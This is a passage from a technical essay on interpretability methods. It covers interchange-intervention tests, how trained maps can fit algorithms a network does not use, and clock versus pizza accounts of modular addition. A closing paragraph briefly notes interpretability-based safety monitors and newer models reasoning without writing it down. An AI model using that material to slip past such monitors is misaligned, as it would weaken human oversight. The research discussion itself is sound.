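An intermediate score is hard to interpret without knowing which interventions failed. As the small network shows, a score of 69% can come from the right algorithm matched to the wrong units. It can also come from an algorithm that is right for only some inputs.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for finding such inputs. They leave out inputs that the network gets wrong, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the account. They then link two inputs if interchanges between them succeed in both directions, and look for large groups in which nearly every pair is linked.

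One of their networks computes (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are each true half the time. At one site in the network, directions meant to stand for the final answer scored 78%. The successful group consisted mostly of inputs for which "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was the same as o₃. The site evidently held o₃ rather than the answer. A site that held only o₃ should score about 81%, because the swap is always right when the source's o₃ is true and right in 62.5% of the remaining cases. The observed 78% is close to that, so it isn't a sign that the original account was mostly right.

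In another test, Li and colleagues gave a language model ten short statements and a question about one of them. They tested the account that the model finds the statement by its position in the list. The account worked well for the first three positions and the last, but poorly for the six in between. Choosing the inputs after seeing the results could make many accounts look good, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict whether the account would work well for new inputs. The classifier also gives a usable description of where the account holds.

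A network may also be partway through a computation at a given layer. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, accounts in which the model had added two of the numbers had intermediate scores, and the account that added the first two scored highest among them. No single layer marked where addition happened. They got better descriptions by assigning different inputs to different algorithms.

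An account with only one internal variable, the final total, scored 100% at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the model adds. A perfect score is therefore informative only if the account makes a falsifiable claim about the steps.

A network may represent a quantity only approximately. Grant and colleagues' counting networks failed more often when the swapped counts were large or far apart. This pattern suggests an imprecise count, whereas errors spread evenly over all counts would be harder to reconcile with a number-like variable.

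### A proposed test of the vector account

No published study appears to have used this method to test whether a navigating agent subtracts its position from its goal. A proposed design follows.

Some earlier work covers parts of this test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that changing an agent's internal plan made it carry out worse plans, as expected. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes a recurrent navigating agent that usually took about 250 steps to settle on its goal. Starting it with a memory state from after it had settled cut that to about 50 steps, and scrambling certain directions in that state removed the benefit. This shows where the useful information is, but not whether it is a position, a goal or a displacement.

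A suitable agent would be a rebuilt version of the one from DeepMind. Its position code x and goal code g are separate inputs to the policy network, so researchers would need to search only for the displacement d, among that network's recurrent units. The two candidate algorithms, with θ for the agent's heading, are:

Vector: d = g − x, move = M(d, θ).
Lookup table: move = T(x, g, θ).

A well-trained lookup table gives the same moves as the vector algorithm, so telling them apart requires leaving some combinations of position and goal out of training. For example, training could include visits to the south-west quarter of the arena and goals in the north-east quarter, but never both in the same episode. A test episode with both would then combine familiar codes in a new way.

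Suppose the arena is 10 units wide. In the base run, the agent is at (3, 7), facing north, with its goal at (7, 3), so it should turn 135° to the right. In the source run, it is at (3, 6), facing east, with its goal at (6, 9), so it should turn 45° to the left. Researchers copy the directions that stand for d from the source into the base. There are then several possible results:

- A turn of 45° to the right is correct for the source's displacement and the base's heading, as the vector account predicts.
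- A turn of 45° to the left means that the directions hold the finished move and not a displacement.
- A turn of 135° to the right means that the swap had no effect.

The quarters matter because a rotation, like a linear decoder, can find a "displacement" in a layer that holds x and g only as plain coordinates, by turning them into their difference and sum. Copying only the difference leaves the sum, and therefore the midpoint between agent and goal, unchanged. In the example, the midpoint is (5, 5), so the altered activity represents an agent at (3.5, 3.5) and a goal at (6.5, 6.5). A lookup table would pass the test if it had a correct entry for that pair, but it has no trained entry for pairs that combine the south-west with the north-east.

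The full set of interchanges would be:

| Copied from a source | Vector account predicts | Result that favours a lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Position alone, or goal alone | The right move for the new pair, familiar or not | Right for familiar pairs, often wrong for new combinations |
| Position and goal from two different runs, chosen to keep the base's displacement | The same move as before | The move changes for new combinations |
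| Displacement alone | The source's displacement with the base's heading | Successes only where the implied pair is familiar |

Researchers should also repeat the search for x and g separately at each site, as Pîslar and colleagues did for their three numbers. If the network performs a subtraction, they should be able to swap position and goal separately at early sites, but only the displacement at later ones. A network that uses a lookup table could show the same pattern, because it no longer needs separate codes for position and goal once it has looked up a direction. Researchers therefore still need the new combinations to distinguish subtraction from a lookup table.

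A periodic code needs more directions because each phase takes two coordinates, its sine and its cosine. A displacement in two dimensions with three grid spacings would need 12 directions, so a search limited to two could miss it entirely. One advantage of periodic codes is that it is harder for the test to find a displacement before the network has computed it, because the difference between two phases involves products of their sines and cosines, which a rotation can't compute.

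When scoring the test, the predicted move should differ from the moves in both unaltered runs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used a similar rule in a grid world. It chose pairs of situations that had no good move in common and in which the agent chose a good move before any change. Only the first move or two should count, because the agent receives its true position again at the next step.

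The search also needs a control with random weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that the search stayed at chance on small random networks but scored higher when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. This was an early sign that the search can succeed even when the network has not learned the algorithm.

The agent may not use a table even if no site passes the test for displacement. In the grid world, researchers could decode the relevant information from the language model, but narrow changes to a single layer did little to steer it, perhaps because the information was spread over many layers. An agent that responds only to its view would also fail the test, but swapping its position or goal would have no effect. The clearest evidence for a table would be much better results for familiar pairs of position and goal than for new combinations. For example, if swaps of position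 and goal gave the right move 95% of the time for familiar pairs and 40% for new combinations, the agent would be using both codes but not subtracting them.

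## When a network passes the test for an algorithm it does not use

The map in distributed alignment search is itself a trained model, and it can produce the outputs an algorithm predicts by routes the network never uses. The score may then be high even though the network does not run the algorithm.

### Maps that are too flexible

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activity, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

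- the possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as texts and digital images do;
- different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
- in every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

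The second assumption excludes some networks. In the small network for judging pairs, the first hidden layer has the same activity for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no map could recover the objects' identities from that layer. But typical language models with random weights almost certainly meet the assumption, and Sutter and colleagues expect it to hold approximately in practice.

The two-stage algorithm, whose variable B₁ is 1 if the first pair match, shows how the proof works. Every input has its own pattern of activity, so a map can rewrite each pattern as two coordinates, the value of B₁ and a number that identifies the input. Suppose B₁ is 1 for input 7, and someone copies in a 0 from another run. No input produces the combination "0, input 7", so the map can turn it back into any pattern of activity, including one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. A map that does this for every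 combination is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Geiger and colleagues regard the result as a stronger version of Putnam's argument about the rock, since the match between network and algorithm survives interventions.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. On the task with two pairs, they compared maps that pick out whole units, maps that rotate the activity, and maps that are reversible neural networks. With rotations, the two-stage algorithm fitted the third layer of a three-layer network much worse than the earlier layers. With a ten-layer network as the map, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. Each kind of map would therefore give a different answer about where the network stores B₁. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

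The language models, from a family called Pythia, had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, while models with 31 and 70 million did not. With flexible maps, the algorithm fitted models of every size almost perfectly when their weights were random. It also fitted the two small trained models, though less well.

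These experiments go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. A model with random weights has no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have learned the task itself. Scores were low when the test sentences contained names the map had not seen in training, so it had learned the task only narrowly.

In practice, flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. An algorithm that stores the first object until the last step stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the layers seem to contain that object's identity. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to extract that information.

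### Joining two unrelated directions

One response is to allow only linear maps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these can mislead too. A parasite feature is a false variable that a search builds from two directions in a network's activity. One direction separates the inputs into two groups and the other steers the output, but the network does not use the first to control the second.

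Their thought experiment starts with a language model that matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a unit that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a map that combines this unit with the direction for verb number can make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

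A small calculation shows how. Let the first coordinate be the inert unit and the second the verb's number, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" then gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). Copying one variable under a linear map changes the base activity to

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the direction the map reads from and w is the direction it writes to. The only restriction is that r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying from "the woman" into "the man" gives (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1), so the model continues with "are". Copying from "the man" into "the woman" gives (−1, −3), and copying between two masculine subjects changes nothing, so in both cases the model continues with "is". The false account predicts all of these results. It is wrong only about swaps between two feminine subjects, where it predicts "are" but the model still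 continues with "is".

Rotations are safer because they have to read and write along the same direction. In this example, even the best rotation moves the second coordinate only from −1 to 0, the border between singular and plural. But if the inert unit ranged from −2 to 2, a rotation would also reach +1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasites, though under stricter conditions than general linear maps.

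The condition for linear maps concerns the gain, which is how far a swap moves the activity along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the separating direction. The gain has to be large enough to change the output when the two inputs belong to different groups, and small enough to leave it alone when they belong to the same group. A suitable map exists if some gain satisfies

(m + t)/D < gain < e/s.

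Here D is the smallest difference between inputs in different groups, s is the largest difference within a group, and t is the threshold for changing the output. Ordinary activity along the steering direction has a largest value of m and comes no closer to the threshold than e. The condition therefore holds when the groups are compact and far apart, even if the property that separates them has no connection to the output that changes.

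Real models can pass the test for a false account without an extra unit. The researchers tested the false gender account on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using sentences whose subjects were all singular. Their map rotated the activity and then applied a linear map to two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. On new sentences, swaps between masculine and feminine subjects strongly shifted the verb in the direction the false account predicts. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

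Nobody would seriously propose that account, so this parasite does little harm. The next case is more worrying because its account is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they add the ones digits, carry one, and add it to the tens. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 set of tests for interpretability methods, proposed that a language model might also have a variable for the carry. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not reveal such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model gets over 99% of these sums right. The slightly more flexible map did reveal one.

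Two results suggest that this variable is a parasite. The researchers repeated the search with deliberately wrong algorithms, in which the carry changes the answer by a whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition works this way, yet every version fitted at least 96.6% of the time.

They also removed the two directions that the map had found. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The drop is slightly larger than usual for random removals, and networks can sometimes compensate for lost parts, so this result alone would not show whether the model relied on the two directions. But if the ones digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that relied on these directions would probably have made far more mistakes. The model may still compute a carry and store it in a form that this search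 can't find.

### The earlier dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a special case, which they called an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

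Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. If we run the network on 1 and copy in activity from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, the units change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1. The output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, as if we had replaced x with 5. The difference between the runs came from the first unit, which normally has no effect on the output, and reached the output through the second unit, which is normally inactive.

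In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The direction was in a layer that, according to an earlier analysis, contributes almost nothing to the task. They considered whether the layer might really contain two copies of this variable, with effects that normally cancel. They thought this unlikely because nearly every layer of this type between two parts that exchange information would have to contain such a pair. They didn't reject the method, and in another part of the model they found a direction for the same variable that held up in further experiments.

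In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the test for an illusion. The test removes the part of a direction that the outgoing weights ignore, and counts the direction as an illusion if most of its effect disappears. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit in the small example, which is the genuine pathway. The outgoing weights are (0, 2, 1), and they respond only to the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of the third unit's direction. Copying along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but copying along that part alone raises it only to 1.8. Because 80% of the effect disappears, the test counts the genuine pathway as an illusion.

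The objection is sound. By the same calculation, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. Rescaling the remaining part to full length doesn't help, because both directions then keep their full effect. However, a faulty test for illusions doesn't make the illusory direction a good explanation of how the network copies its input.

Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the suspicious directions in GPT-2 fitted badly. The swaps gave the predicted name in only 0.0 to 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and Wu and colleagues took this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The poor fit was a good reason to doubt that illusions were a practical problem, but that reason doesn't apply to the addition experiment, where even the deliberately wrong versions fitted at least 96.6% of the time.

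Parasites are also a broader category than the 2023 illusions. The steering direction can be active on ordinary text, and the separating direction can be used elsewhere in the model. For example, a language model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", even though gender has no bearing on "is" and "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues define the problem by the missing connection between the two directions, so the objection about ignored weights doesn't affect their definition. Their account is weak in that they don't define "connected" exactly. They offer two signs that directions are independent: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't change how the other affects the output. They consider either sign generally sufficient, but neither is necessary.

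### Many accounts of one small network

Incompatible accounts can also pass without any trained map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks, for each input, whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

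Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and listed every consistent way to label each circuit's units as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 in total. In a separate search, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 different alignments.

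As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

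These counts overstate how many serious rivals there are. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, two of the labellings differ only in the output gate, which is "not A" in one and "B and not A" in the other, where A and B are the two units before it. The gates disagree only when A and B are both 0, which no input to that circuit produces. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so it constrains an account much less than a navigation task would. Still, some of the passing accounts describe different steps, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

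### What each reply costs

The simplest reply is to restrict the maps, usually to rotations. Some evidence supports this choice. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned to complete the sentences with names, the best rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while a flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't turn this into a formal argument for rotations. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the rotation may have learned part of the task too.

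Restricting the search to rotations can also hide real variables. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that memorise a sequence of symbols by using the direction of the activity to encode each symbol and the size of the activity to encode its position. A rotation can't separate the two, so the search would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't store the sequence in order. This may be a minor problem for language models, since Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that has been shown to store a variable this way.

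Another reply is to demand that the map work on new inputs. This would have caught the maps that memorised names, but it doesn't catch parasites. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map on short reviews of things like films and meals, so that the topic appeared to control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. They then tested it on reviews using nouns and adjectives left out of training, such as "concert" and "breakfast". Swapping the topic still made the answer predicted by the false account about 37 times more probable relative to the other answer. The model distinguishes food from entertainment in general, so the parasite generalises too.

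Geiger and colleagues keep their liberal definition of implementation but judge explanations by what they predict. For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces are alike in the same way. If the child uses the two-stage algorithm and can tell "up" from "down", the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Failure would show that the child's internal variable stood for sameness of faces, not sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task.

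This is probably the best of the replies, because it tests the account on cases that the search never saw. However, researchers have to decide which new cases matter, and it gives no reason to prefer either of two accounts that predict the same behaviour. It also makes the choice of map depend on how the system learns. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, so a researcher can't choose one kind of map in advance and use it everywhere.

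Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting several explanations for different purposes. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to control a network might likewise accept any account that lets them do so. But this means giving up the claim that the network uses one algorithm and not another. Giving up that claim seems unwarranted for the vector account, because testing new combinations of position and goal can distinguish subtraction from a lookup table, even if it can't distinguish between every possible version of subtraction.

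### Controls for an alignment test

No single control catches every false match, so a tester needs several.

| Control | Failure it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the search on the same architecture with random weights | The map has learned the task | Parasites built from directions that training created |
| Search for a deliberately wrong algorithm | The search can fit accounts the network doesn't use, including parasites | False matches for other algorithms |
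| Test on inputs left out of the map's training | The map has memorised its examples | Parasites that generalise |
| Limit the map's complexity, and report the score for each kind of map | The account fits only because the map is flexible | Parasites that need only a simple map |
| Check that the two halves of the feature are connected | The map has joined unrelated directions | Connections that run through other parts of the network |

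A wrong algorithm that fails the test proves little by itself, because the one that stores the first object stayed near chance even with flexible maps. A well-chosen wrong algorithm matches the real account in everything except the point in question, as the versions of addition with the wrong carry did. It should also agree with the network's normal behaviour, or it will fail before anyone swaps anything.

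To check the connection, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activity for randomly chosen prompts to points across the plane defined by the two coordinates their map had found. They recorded how the output changed at each point, then marked where the unaltered prompts lay. For ordinary number agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasites, the two groups of prompts differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, so the difference between the groups normally had no effect on the output.

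Researchers could apply the same check to displacement in the proposed test of a navigating agent. Before any swap, the network's activations should already differ along the direction that steers the agent, depending on whether the goal is on the left or the right. Removing that direction should also disrupt the agent's turns, unless the network has a second copy of the displacement.

Researchers could test a wrong account based on the texture of the walls, which changes between episodes. This account predicts that copying in a different texture reverses the agent's turn and that copying in the same texture leaves it unchanged. Suppose swaps of displacement give the predicted turn 95% of the time. If the texture account scores 93% with the same kind of map, the 95% is hardly evidence that the agent computes a displacement. If the texture account and several other wrong accounts stay near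 chance, the 95% is much stronger evidence.

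## Checking against the weights and choosing the level of detail

The controls for alignment tests are necessary because somebody has trained a map between the network and the algorithm. In a small enough network, researchers can do without the map and compare an account with the weights directly. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, which is addition that wraps round. Given two numbers a and b, the network has to output

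c = (a + b) mod n,

the remainder after dividing a + b by n. With n = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can run all of them.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined small transformers that had learned this task and found sine waves of three to eight different frequencies in the weights and activations.

### Adding on a circle

The waves come from the way the network represents numbers. For each frequency f, the embedding of a number (the list of activations that stands for it) places the number on a circle:

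E_a = (cos θ_a, sin θ_a), where θ_a = 2πfa/n.

With f = 1, the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock face. With f = 10 and n = 59, neighbours on the circle are 6 apart, because 10 × 6 is 60, which wraps round to 1.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain why training favours a circle. A network with 97 possible answers could separate them better by spreading them over 96 dimensions. But the extra separation lowers the loss only slightly, while the penalty on large weights, which training usually includes, grows with the number of answers. In their theory, the network uses a single circle, whereas most trained networks use several.

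Researchers have proposed two ways for a network to add numbers on a circle. The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described, adds the angles. It relies on the identity

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and a similar one for the sine, so the network has to multiply parts of one embedding by parts of the other. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between input positions. The result is a point on the circle at the angle of the answer.

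In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued that other networks use a "pizza" algorithm, which adds the two embeddings as vectors. The standard formulas for adding cosines and sines give

E_a + E_b = 2 cos(πf(a − b)/n) × (cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n)).

The part in brackets is a point at half the angle of a + b, and the factor in front of it depends on a − b. The vector sum is therefore long when a and b are close together on the circle and close to zero when they are on opposite sides. With n = 59 and f = 1, two inputs that are 29 apart give a sum of length 0.05. With f = 2, the same inputs give a length of 2.00, so a second frequency can compensate for input pairs where the first gives a sum near zero.

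Halving the angle also means that pairs of numbers with the same answer can have vector sums that point in opposite directions. For example, 10 + 20 and 45 + 44 both give 30 when n is 59, but their vector sums are opposite. Later layers have to treat opposite directions as the same answer.

Zhong and colleagues associated the clock with networks that learn their own attention and the pizza with networks whose attention is fixed and uniform. They used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

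- Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score changes when someone nudges E_a with how it changes when someone nudges E_b. In a pure pizza network only the sum matters, so the two effects are identical and the measure is 1. In a pure clock network their similarity is cos(θ_a − θ_b), which averages zero over all pairs.
- Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a share of its variation over all pairs. It is low for a pizza network, where the score depends heavily on a − b, and high for a clock network.

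### What the weights show

Neither measurement shows how the units do the addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a formula for a single unit in the first layer. Before ReLU, the unit computes

cos(θ_a − φ) + cos(θ_b − ψ),

and its outgoing weight to each answer c is proportional to cos(θ_c − φ − ψ). A unit therefore has a frequency, two phases (φ and ψ) and a strength.

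This is enough to add. Suppose that φ and ψ are equal. The two cosines then combine into

2 cos(πf(a − b)/n) × cos(πf(a + b)/n − φ).

ReLU cuts off the negative half of this wave, and a wave with its negative half missing contains a component at twice the frequency, which undoes the halving of the angle. If many units have phases spread evenly round the circle, the other components cancel when the output weights add everything up. What remains is

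score of c ∝ |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c),

which is highest when c is the correct answer. No unit multiplies one input by the other. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues described this kind of summing over units as numerical integration.

McCracken and colleagues tested the formula by substituting it for units in networks with one to four layers, trained under many settings, and then running the networks. In plain feedforward networks, they could replace every unit in every layer and keep 100% accuracy on test pairs. In transformers, the formula fitted the first layer well, but later layers also needed terms in a + b.

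This is stronger evidence than a high score from a trained map. Four numbers have to reproduce a unit's activation on 3,481 inputs, which leaves almost no room to memorise answers. The formula also links the phase of a unit's outgoing weights to the phases of its incoming ones, and we would have no reason to expect that link if someone had joined two unrelated directions to make a false variable. But a rough formula may still give high accuracy, because the correct answer only has to score higher than the others. In narrower networks, some units also respond to a second frequency.

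### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us replace one large modular sum with several small ones. For n = 12, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together identify the answer, just as they identified each place on the 12-place track.

A prime n such as 59 has no factors between 1 and itself, but a frequency f can still narrow down the answer c. With n = 59 and f = 10, the numbers closest to c on the circle are c ± 6, then c ± 12. With f = 15, they are c ± 4, then c ± 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency gives every candidate k a score of cos(2πf(k − c)/n), and the network adds the scores across frequencies.

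Two frequencies may not be enough. The number c + 12 is two steps from the correct answer, c, on one circle and three on the other, so it scores 0.98 + 0.95 = 1.93, almost as much as c's 2. Adding a third frequency, f = 1, gives c + 12 a total of 2.22, compared with 3 for c.

McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

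m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, a probability of 90% and a margin of 10%, five frequencies are enough, and 13 are enough for a modulus ten thousand times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. A feedforward network with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding is an exception, because it uses every available frequency (29 for n = 59). McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so sharply.

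McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever n has factors. With n = 66, networks did favour frequencies that divide 66, but often learned only one of these alongside several that don't. They loosened the account to cover both kinds of frequency. The looser account is easier to satisfy, and its definition of an approximate coset puts no useful limit on the length of the run. The account still excludes a memorised table, and its bound on frequencies could have turned out wrong.

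A second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), addresses the clock and the pizza directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues trained hundreds of networks with n = 59 and four designs: learned attention, uniform attention, no attention with the two embeddings added, and no attention with the two embeddings side by side. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and studied the shape of each group's activity before ReLU.

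They prove that, for units that follow the formula, the phases determine this shape. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the activity forms a flat disc, the set of all vector sums E_a + E_b. If the phases are independent, it forms a torus, with a going round one circle and b round the other. The clock's circle can't occur in these units in either case.

Three of the four designs, including the one with learned attention, mostly produced discs. Only the design with the embeddings side by side produced a torus. The researchers also downloaded one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had called a clock. In the group of units they examined, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, as in a pizza network. They then recorded which input pair activated each unit most and compared the distributions between designs. The two attention designs differed by 0.03, on a scale where zero means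 identical, while each differed from the side-by-side design by 0.17 to 0.20. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two attention designs implement the same algorithm.

Some of their own results count against this conclusion. The two attention designs differed by 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, one of the measurements from 2023, and the paper labels this difference very strong. Networks with learned attention covered a wide range between the extremes. Both attention designs were far from the design that only adds the embeddings, and according to a caption in the appendix, they are not performing vector addition. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer units also contain the clock's term in a + b. The evidence therefore shows that the first layer of "clock" networks is much more like that of "pizza" networks than researchers had thought, but it does not show that the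 two designs compute the answer in exactly the same way.

### Which level of detail to choose

The two papers are easier to reconcile if we specify the level of detail at which we compare the networks.

| Description | Do clock and pizza differ? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The network computes (a + b) mod n | No | The correct answer to every pair |
| It scores candidates at several frequencies and adds the scores | No | The number of frequencies it needs, and smaller margins if one is missing |
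| It gets each score by adding angles, or by adding vectors | Yes | Which pairs have weak scores, and what happens if an embedding changes length |
| It has these particular phases and weights | Yes, and so do any two networks | The effect of changing any single unit |

We therefore can't say which algorithm a network "really" uses until we state the level of detail. Naming one of Marr's levels isn't specific enough, because the second and third rows both belong to his algorithmic level. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that interpretability researchers usually choose their level of abstraction arbitrarily, for instance because an earlier study used it.

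A better rule is to choose the coarsest description that still predicts the effects of interventions and the failures on new inputs. Suppose an experimenter removes one frequency from a network and measures its average accuracy. The first row predicts no particular effect. The second row is detailed enough for this experiment because it predicts that margins will shrink and errors will become more likely, whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

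It is too coarse if the experimenter wants to know which pairs will fail. Removing a frequency from a pizza network should mainly harm pairs that are nearly opposite on the remaining circles, and those pairs should also be the first to fail on new inputs if someone adds noise. In a clock network, errors should be unrelated to a − b.

Changing the length of an embedding would separate the two algorithms even more clearly. For example, with n = 12, a single frequency of 1, a = 0 and b = 3, the embedding of a could be made three times as long. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the angle of the result doesn't change and the answer is still 3. The pizza algorithm adds the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1), which gives an angle of 18.4° instead of 45°. Doubling that angle gives 36.9°, and since consecutive numbers are 30° apart, the nearest answer is 1. A network that mixes the two methods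 should give a result between these two, and the results for learned attention suggest that some networks would.

The description this rule selects depends on which interventions the researcher tries. Only the full list of weights predicts every effect if any weight may be changed, while the first row is enough if nothing is changed. The researcher therefore has to list the interventions, the new inputs and the acceptable error before comparing descriptions. A coarse description chosen this way is still a substantive claim, because its prediction for any listed intervention or input could be wrong by more than the acceptable error.

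The same choice arises for a navigating agent with a periodic position code, because subtracting one phase from another is modular addition with one sign reversed. If the agent subtracted with the pizza algorithm, the strength of its signal at each grid spacing would depend on g + x, the sum of goal and position. Shifting both codes by the same amount would then change the signal's strength but not the displacement. The description "the agent subtracts position from goal" would be enough to predict the direction of its moves in the common-shift test, but predicting when noise makes it hesitate or turn the wrong way would require a finer description.

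### What is possible in large models

Researchers can thoroughly check an account of a modular addition network because they know the exact function and can run every input. Neither is true of a large language model. Vilas and colleagues cite work suggesting that finding explanations at the finest levels may be computationally infeasible in large models. Researchers can still trace a small part of a model through its weights, but the rest of the model may affect that part on inputs they haven't tried.

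Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from seeking complete accounts of networks. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes how the Google DeepMind team turned during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to aim at a full understanding of a network's mechanisms but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey also says that complete accounts have proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider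 them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more optimistic about studying the networks themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test short written descriptions of units, for example by using them to predict when a unit will be active. Summarising their evidence in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. A small average rise can hide large errors on rare prompts, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

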